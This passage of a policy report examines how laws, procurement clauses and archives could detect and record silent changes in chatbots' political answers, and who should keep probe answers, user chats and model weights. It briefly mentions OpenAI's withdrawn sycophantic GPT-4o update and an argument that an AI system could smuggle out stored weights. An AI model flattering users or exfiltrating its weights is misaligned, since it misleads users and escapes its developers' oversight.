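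Few people would see these records. The EU's AI Office can get them only by request, and must give a legal basis and a purpose, ask only for the items it strictly needs, and protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on the model receive the parts meant for them, and can ask for any further information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits. The developer normally has 14 days to answer. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information.

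Whether a silent change appears in the documentation depends on how the company made it. If a company retrained its model and the answers on abortion shifted as a side effect, it would probably have to update its description of the training, but it would not have to mention abortion. If it changed only the chatbot's system prompt, it might not have to update the underlying model's documentation at all. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the European Commission's guidelines contain one numerical threshold for a substantial modification, based on computing power. That threshold mainly concerns further training, which editing a system prompt does not involve.

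Providers of the most powerful models have further duties, but the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) specifies that these duties concern models, not AI systems, even though a model's risks depend partly on the software around it. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents that involve serious harm. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights. A more favourable answer about one political party would not normally fall into any of these categories.

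According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by demanding information or access to a model. An outside monitor with good evidence of an unexplained change could try to persuade the AI Office to request the records.

#### US federal purchases

The US has no general law on the political answers AI models give, but the federal government sets conditions for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which these models should be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

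This wording leaves out many silent changes, such as a political shift that is an unintentional side effect of retraining. It also gives developers a reason to disclose their system prompts, since a developer could argue that a slanted instruction in a published prompt is readily accessible to users, whereas the same instruction in a hidden prompt would break the rule.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Agencies must ask every seller of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. If an agency wants more assurance, it may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and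 the results of tests for political bias. A footnote says agencies should "consider" requiring new disclosures when a seller adds features or components. An agency could comply by considering this requirement and deciding against it, but it would then have no contractual right to be told when a seller changes a prompt.

The memo applies to new contracts and, where practicable, to existing ones, but not to national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) made it mandatory purchasing policy for its own contracts in May 2026. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts. The first criticism is especially relevant to silent changes, because a seller's evaluation from the day of purchase becomes less informative with each later update.

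The GSA, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, went further and wrote a duty to report changes into its contracts. The clause went through two public drafts:

| Version | Duty on political content | Notice of a change that worsens bias or truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Commercial efforts to follow the principles of truthfulness and neutrality | Within seven days of identifying it |
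| June 2026 draft | Must ensure that the model follows them | Within seven days of identifying it, with an exception for emergencies |
| Final clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts to make factual answers accurate and objective | Within seven days |

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required a notice to describe the change, its purpose, how the company had evaluated it, and any new limitations. It also asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to run the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major replacement, which would have given agencies time to compare the models' answers. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the June draft required 30 days' warning of planned material changes, such as replacing a model.

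The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgements and most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" after commenters objected. GSA kept the seven-day notice, which covers any material change that materially increases bias in the output, weakens safety guardrails, or makes answers less accurate or truthful.

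This is the only rule in the first table that would clearly cover some silent changes in political answers, but it has large gaps. A contractor need only report changes for the worse, and it makes the first judgement about whether bias has increased. If an update moved a model from the left towards the centre, the contractor could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The seven-day deadline is also long compared with how long some changes last. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o within a week of releasing it, so a notice could have arrived after the withdrawal.

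Agencies often buy a model through a reseller, which can't report an update that the developer hasn't disclosed to it. Vought acknowledges that the information available in such cases depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Pullin and colleagues raised a similar objection to the June draft, noting that some developers might not even know their model was supporting a federal contract. The final clause extends its duties to subcontractors that work on a model processing government data, which should help when the developer is one of them.

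The clause also lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. If agencies repeated the same tests regularly, they could detect changes that a contractor had missed or concealed. But both the notices and the tests serve the government as a customer. The March draft did not require it to reveal its test questions, and a member of the public using the same company's chatbot would not be told of any change the tests found.

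#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and, for large developers, an assessment of catastrophic risks, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

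A retrained model might count as substantially modified, in which case the public would learn of the new version, but not necessarily that it answered questions about immigration differently, because the report doesn't have to cover political content. A small edit to a system prompt would probably not require a report at all. Developers must also notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, but those involve dangers such as stolen model weights or a loss of control that injures people.

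New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A change in a model's political answers would not be a safety incident on its own, so the reporting deadline would not apply to it.

### Terms of service and a safe harbour for researchers

Because companies have so few duties to disclose, the public depends on outsiders to test the models, and the companies' terms of service may restrict that testing. Abraham and Bucknall found such restrictions at six of the nine companies. Cohere's terms prohibit use of the service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, which they could interpret to include some benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI also bans benchmarking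 explicitly.

The figure of six overstates the legal risk to a university or newspaper. Abraham and Bucknall treat a restriction on competitors as equivalent to a direct ban, but a researcher who asks a chatbot about abortion every week is not developing a competing product. The best-known case of enforcement was against a competitor: in July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause on competing products. Press reports named benchmarking as one of the concerns.

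Even a small risk matters to a long-running project, though, because a company can stop a test by closing the account, without winning a lawsuit. That would be a nuisance for a one-off study, but it would interrupt a monitor's series of measurements. A cautious university lawyer might also advise against starting a project whose permission depends on how a company reads its own terms.

Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour, which would protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that AI companies voluntarily commit to protecting good-faith safety research from legal action and account suspensions. Such a commitment could take effect sooner than a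 law, but the companies could withdraw it.

The suggested ban on commercial purposes, if strict, could exclude newspapers, which have run some of the most prominent tests of political answers, and companies such as NewsGuard. It would be better to require that testers publish their results and not use the answers to build a competing model. Testers should notify the company only after a round is complete, because if they had to identify their accounts before collecting answers, the company could treat those accounts differently.

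The federal government has already secured a similar protection for itself. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the new clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. A company therefore can't use a benchmarking restriction in its ordinary terms to stop an agency from testing a model the agency has bought, but independent researchers have no comparable protection.

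## Who should hold the records

Even if the law protected testers, the records they collect could disappear. A research group may save three years of answers on a university server and lose the server when its grant runs out. Somebody has to keep the records for decades, and who should do it depends on the kind of record.

### Four kinds of record

| Record | Who can create it | Who can safely read it | Main threats |
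|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to probe questions | Anyone with an account | Everyone, once hidden questions have retired | Closed accounts, lapsed funding |
| Documents about models, such as system prompts and changelogs | Providers write them, and anyone can copy the published ones | Everyone | Quiet edits, blocked crawlers |
| Real users' conversations | Providers, or users who donate their own | Vetted researchers | Deletion, leaks, privacy law |
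| Weights of retired models | Providers | Very few people | Theft, bankruptcy |

Probe answers are the easiest to share because they reveal almost nothing about the person who asked. Real conversations can contain medical histories and confessions, but they show what people actually ask and how a product answers users whose earlier chats it remembers. Stored weights are the only one of the four kinds of record that can be tested with new questions, so they might help in a dispute in 2030 about a subject that nobody tested in 2026.

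### Providers and their old weights

The best argument for leaving the records with the providers is that nobody else has a complete set. Anthropic, for example, could probably use its own logs to find out why Claude Opus 5's answers changed for several days in September 2026, which Vasilyev could not establish from outside. The objection is that a provider would be keeping the evidence about its own conduct, and could delete it or decline to look at it.

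Anthropic has made the most definite promise about weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each model it retires and to interview the model about its development and use. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Asking a model a few hundred standard questions on its last day would be more useful for detecting drift than the interview.

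Storing a model costs far less than keeping it in service. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill two terabytes, which costs around $500 a year to store at typical cloud prices. Keeping it ready to answer might take 16 high-end chips at a combined $50 an hour, or about $440,000 a year. Anthropic gives this kind of expense as its reason for retiring models.

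Other companies have done less. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians, but this was a social media post, not a policy. xAI published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5, in August 2025, so anyone can now keep a copy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs, and asked for practical ways to preserve access as well.

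Anthropic's promise does not provide for an outside keeper, so it would lapse if the company failed, when an outside copy would matter most. The standard remedy in business software is escrow, in which the developer deposits its source code with a third party, who releases it to customers if the developer goes bankrupt. The promise also covers "models", and it is unclear whether that includes every variant a company serves under one name. Besides the unexplained change in Opus 5, Vasilyev found that Anthropic probably served a second configuration of Claude Sonnet 5 for several days in September 2026. The company may not have kept that configuration.

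In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues that keeping some weights would be reckless. If a model turned out to be able to help build biological weapons, a thief could steal the stored copy or an AI system could smuggle it out, so Häggström argues that Anthropic should break its promise to keep that model's weights. Giving copies to outside keepers would add more places to steal from. But the danger shrinks as a model ages, because freely downloadable models tend to catch up with the leading hosted ones. An outside deposit could therefore start several years after a model's retirement, except for models whose abilities are still dangerous.

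### What stored weights could settle

Suppose testers say that a chatbot's account of a war changed between March and April, and the provider has kept the weights from both months. An auditor could load each set, use the same system prompt, switch search off and ask each the testers' question 300 times. If the two sets give clearly different answers, the new weights can explain the change. If the answers are similar, the cause probably lies in the surrounding software, the search results or the testers' own work.

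The auditor could also check whether the saved answers are plausible by comparing them with reruns. If a claim appears in 18 of the testers' 20 saved answers but in none of 300 reruns, the rerun system almost certainly makes that claim less than 1% of the time (the 95% upper limit for zero cases in n trials is about 3/n). Either somebody invented the saved answers, or they came from a system that differed in some important way from the one used for the reruns.

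That difference might be hard to find, because the weights are only one part of what produced the original answers:

- The *system prompt* may be missing. Anthropic, for example, does not publish the versions it uses in chats with search on.
- The *search index* will have changed, even if the same pages are still online.
- The *router* may have sent the request elsewhere, as happened to some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025.
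- The *serving software* may have had a fault, like the one that put stray Thai and Chinese characters into Claude's English answers that summer.

A company that keeps a model's weights should also keep the prompts, the classifiers, the serving software and a dated log of which parts ran together. For the week of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, only that log would show an auditor which weights and prompt to load for a given hour. Even with all of these parts, sampling noise would prevent an exact repeat, so an auditor could recover at most the distribution of answers under stated conditions.

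Old software may also need chips that nobody makes any more. An operator who later moves a model to new hardware can compare its answers with probe answers saved when the model was originally in use, so the archive is useful even to someone who has the weights.

### Users' conversations and the ChatGPT logs

OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). A copyright lawsuit interrupted that practice for four and a half months. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations joined it. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

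| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete |
| 26 September 2025 | The duty to keep new logs ends |
| November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed |
| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds that order |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs |
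| 9 July 2026 | The news organisations ask the court to penalise OpenAI |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI argues that its expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million chats |

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The order still requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep new logs from accounts linked to a list of websites that the plaintiffs named. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can access the data from April to September 2025.

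The 20 million chats are a separate collection, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the plaintiffs had asked for 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI objects that the Times was invading the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case. It says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. The other 88 million logs date from before OpenAI added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

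In their joint July motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats and compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form, and that deletions continued after the May 2025 order. A lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). These are one side's allegations, and the motion appears to be undecided. The figure of 24 copies also comes from one side's argument, as summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their main claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

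This sample could be the best existing record for studying drift in what a chatbot told the public. It averages more than 800,000 chats a month over two years. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found that 3.9% of chats in smaller collections concerned politics. If the same share holds here, the sample contains about 780,000 political conversations. But OpenAI handed it over for a copyright case, under tight controls, and researchers can't use it to study other questions.

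The handover also showed how privacy measures can ruin such a record. When OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, an AI tool had made over 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per chat. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. Redacting every personal name would especially damage political chats, because a question like "Should [name] resign?" means little without the name.

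Missing chats can bias a sample too. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced over a million of the selected chats because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had searched the web. If so, the sample underrepresents the answers most likely to change with the news.

Consent avoids much of the legal trouble. Zu combined three public collections, which together hold 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. The largest, WildChat, has 3.18 million chats with ChatGPT services, along with the time and rough location of each. Its users had agreed to the collection and release of their conversations. The others come from a website for comparing models and from chats that users had made public through share links. None of the three is a representative sample of AI users. People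 who know that strangers may read their chats probably ask fewer embarrassing questions, and few of them ask the same question in the same words month after month. Donated conversations are therefore better for choosing which subjects a monitor should cover than for measuring drift directly.

### The Internet Archive

The Internet Archive already saves chatbot answers and the pages that AI companies publish, and anyone can read its copies for free. It depends on neither the providers nor a government department. *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026), by Fight for the Future, a group campaigning on the Archive's behalf, cites research that 38% of web pages from a decade ago are no longer accessible and that the Wayback Machine has saved 15% of those. That is a good argument for the Archive but also a warning about its coverage, since by the same figures the other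 85% of the lost pages are gone.

In October 2024 attackers stole the account details of 31 million of the Archive's users, including email addresses and scrambled passwords, while others flooded its site with traffic. The Archive took its services offline. It reported that its collections were safe, and the Wayback Machine was readable again within a week, but the public could not save new pages on demand until early November. A monitor that relied on the Archive alone would therefore have had a gap in its records during the last weeks of a US presidential campaign.

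The Archive has also fought expensive lawsuits. Book publishers sued it over its lending of scanned books and won, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2024. A year later, the Archive settled another lawsuit with record companies.

News publishers created a different problem in 2026 by restricting the Archive. By April, 23 news organisations, including the New York Times and USA Today, were blocking its crawler (Lozo, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive*, 2026). They fear that AI companies will train on the Archive's copies of their articles without paying. The Guardian lets the crawler in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages (WIRED, *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril*, 2026). In May, the journalism site Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local US outlets that limit the Archive's access (Techdirt,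 *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, 2026). The two counts cover different kinds of outlet and different restrictions, so they don't measure growth from April to May.

The Archive's *A Thank You to Journalists Supporting the Wayback Machine* (Graham, 2026) calls the publishers' concern unfounded, and hundreds of journalists have signed a letter supporting the Archive. Mark Graham says the Archive has controls against large-scale extraction and is negotiating to regain access. But The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* points out that the Archive's good intentions can't fully resolve the concern, because the publishers are worried about what third parties do with the copies.

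The Archive can still ask chatbots questions despite the blocking, but changed answers become harder to explain. If a chatbot cites a newspaper article that the publisher later rewrites, and the Archive has no copy of the original, nobody may be able to tell whether a change in the chatbot's answer came from the article or the model.

### National libraries and legal deposit

Legal deposit requires publishers to give copies of their works to designated libraries. Several countries have extended it to websites, including Denmark in 2005, France in 2006 and the UK in 2013. British law lets six libraries copy UK websites without asking permission, so a British newspaper that blocks the Internet Archive can't keep its articles out of the British Library. Taxes fund the work, and these libraries have been preserving material for longer than any other institution on the list.

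The main weakness of libraries is limited public access. Readers can see most of the UK's deposited web pages only on the libraries' premises, and Denmark restricts its collection to researchers because it contains personal data. Libraries are also vulnerable to attack. The UK Web Archive was unavailable for more than a year after criminals attacked the British Library with ransomware in October 2023.

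Governments wrote these laws for publications, which probably don't include a chatbot's answer to one person or model weights that never leave a company's servers. A monitor could still use the existing law by publishing the answers to its probes on a British website, which the libraries are entitled to copy. Most documents about models come from American companies and fall outside British law unless a company publishes them from the UK.

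A new deposit law for AI could start small, by requiring any company that offers a chatbot to the public to deposit every system prompt, with its dates of use, and a hash of each set of weights. The library could keep the prompts closed for a year or two to protect commercial secrets. US copyright registration already allows partial deposits like this. Software companies can register a program by submitting the first and last 25 pages of its code with the secrets blacked out.

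Requiring the weights themselves would be much harder, at least in the US. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not make a small publisher, Valancourt Books, hand over copies of its books without compensation. An AI company would surely cite that case if Congress demanded a model that had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

A library that holds the records also needs to be able to give researchers access to them. In 2010 Twitter agreed to give the Library of Congress its entire archive of public tweets. At the end of 2017 the library stopped collecting every tweet and became selective, and it had still not opened the collection to researchers. It had taken on billions of short texts without a workable plan for access, and an archive of user conversations could easily stay closed for the same reason.

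### Universities and shared infrastructure

University researchers ran the 2024 election study and built AI Watchman, so they have the relevant skills. They also have experience with sensitive data. ICPSR, a social science archive at the University of Michigan, lets approved researchers analyse confidential files in a secure environment. It has operated since 1962 on fees from member universities as well as grants.

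Metaxa and Engler make the most developed case for a shared academic system. They point out that federally supported studies follow the same people for years to track education, family finances and the labour market, while the monitoring of AI models is at an early stage. They want foundations and universities to build shared infrastructure, and AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access. They also propose that a future US administration revive the social science directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and fund a programme on the information ecosystem that includes monitoring AI models.

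At the 20 or so repeats per prompt that Metaxa and Engler recommend, running AI Watchman weekly would cost between $224,000 and $286,000 a year, which is too much for most departments but affordable for ten universities sharing the cost. Both work on AI Watchman, so they would benefit from this arrangement, and they don't set out a budget or say who would control the questions. A single shared system would also remove the protection of having separate teams run the same queries. Universities would do better to share storage, software and translations while at least two teams collect answers separately.

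Public funding brings political risk. In 2025 the NSF cancelled hundreds of grants, many of them for research on misinformation. Private universities face political pressure too. Stanford largely wound down its Internet Observatory in 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations into its work on election rumours. A project that publishes the political leanings of chatbots would attract similar attention from whichever party disliked the results.

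Metaxa and Engler's other argument draws on social media research, which relied on data that companies chose to provide. Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023, including an academic programme that had offered up to 10 million tweets a month. The cheapest plan for large-scale use then cost $42,000 a month, and the company told some universities to delete data obtained under earlier contracts unless they signed the new one. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024, less than three months before the US election. Its replacement is open to academics and non-profits that apply, but not to most newsrooms.

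This danger is smaller for probe answers, because testers buy the same product as everyone else and keep their own copies of the answers. It would apply fully to a programme in which a provider gave researchers real conversations.

### Newsrooms, regulators and AI security institutes

Newsrooms are good at drawing attention to a change, and they have lawyers who know libel and privacy law. The Times obtained a court order for logs that no academic could have demanded. But many newsrooms have money at stake. OpenAI lists more than 20 publications as partners, including the Atlantic, Condé Nast and News Corp, while the Times is suing it. A partnership doesn't always silence a newsroom, since the Washington Post signed one with OpenAI in 2025 and still published the test in which GPT-5.5 took the left's side most often. Newsrooms are also poor at keeping records for the long term. In 2024 the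 owner of MTV News took its website down, removing more than two decades of articles from the live web.

Regulators can demand records that companies would not volunteer, and they can press companies to give others access. In December 2025, for example, the EU fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers data they were legally entitled to. AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have the expertise to handle model weights.

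Government bodies should not keep the main records of models' political answers, because many of those answers are about governments. Ministers can also change a body's remit. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

### The keepers compared

| Keeper | Independence | Lasting funds | Technical skill | Public access | Privacy and legal exposure |
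|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | None from themselves | Good while the company lasts | Highest | Very little | Already hold the data; courts can demand it |
| Internet Archive | Good from both providers and governments | Donations and fees | High for web pages | Best | Copyright suits; publishers' blocks |
| National libraries | Good from providers, limited from governments | Best | High for preservation, lower for AI | Often reading rooms only | Strong legal right to copy publications |
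| Universities | Fair; some take money from providers or the state | Short grants, with exceptions | High | Good, with secure rooms for private data | Ethics review; political pressure |
| Newsrooms | Mixed, because of licensing deals and lawsuits | Weak | Varies | Good for stories, often poor for data | Used to libel claims |
| Regulators and AI security institutes | Good from providers, none from governments | Depends on politics | High | Little | Can compel disclosure; bound by secrecy |

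No institution is well suited to keeping every kind of record. A provider is the obvious place to keep dangerous model weights securely, but it should not hold the only copy of the answers that show it made a change.

### A divided arrangement

One workable division would give each kind of record to the institutions that are best at keeping it:

- *Probe answers*: a university and a newsroom in different countries each run the 40-question programme costed earlier, with separate accounts and separate funding. They exchange timestamped copies, publish the answers, and deposit them with the Internet Archive and a national library.
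- *Documents*: the Archive and the library both capture providers' published prompts, changelogs and policies every day.
- *User conversations*: a university data archive recruits volunteers who donate their chats. Approved researchers can analyse the chats in a secure environment but can't take copies away.
- *Weights*: the provider keeps them, along with prompts, software and a configuration log, and lodges a hash of each set with the library. A regulator can order a supervised rerun.

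The salaries and fees below are rough assumptions:

| Part | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Queries for two teams | $8,000 |
| One full-time post, split between the teams | $150,000 |
| Tracking and checking documents | $20,000 |
| Payments to 1,000 volunteers at $5 a month | $60,000 |
| Secure storage, vetting and support for researchers | $100,000 |
| Supervised reruns of old weights | $10,000 |
| Total | $348,000 |

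The queries make up about 2% of the bill, so the cheaper model access that Metaxa and Engler ask for would help this small programme very little. Without the volunteers and the secure archive, the total falls to $188,000. Funding the full arrangement permanently would take an endowment of about $8.7 million, paying out 4% a year.

Suppose that in 2031 a politician claims that a chatbot softened its answers on Taiwan in May 2027. A historian could count the claims in the answers both teams saved in April and June 2027. If both sets show the same shift, the captured documents may reveal a new prompt or model version introduced in May. The donated chats could then show whether ordinary users received similar answers. If the cause were still unclear, the regulator could order a rerun, and the hash in the library would show whether the provider had loaded the weights it registered in 2027.

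The arrangement has weak points. A provider could close both teams' accounts in the same week. It could also register the hash of one model and serve another, although a rerun that did not match the saved answers would raise suspicion. The volunteers would not represent all users, and some would edit or withhold the chats that matter most.

Publishing the answers also carries legal risks. In 2025 a Norwegian man filed a privacy complaint because ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he murdered two of his children. Publishing such an answer in an archive would spread the falsehood further, so the keepers need a rule for withholding accusations against private individuals while keeping the sealed original. News articles retrieved by a chatbot pose a similar problem, since the publishers who block the Internet Archive would probably object to a second public copy of their text. These articles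 may have to stay in the library's reading room, where fewer people can check them.
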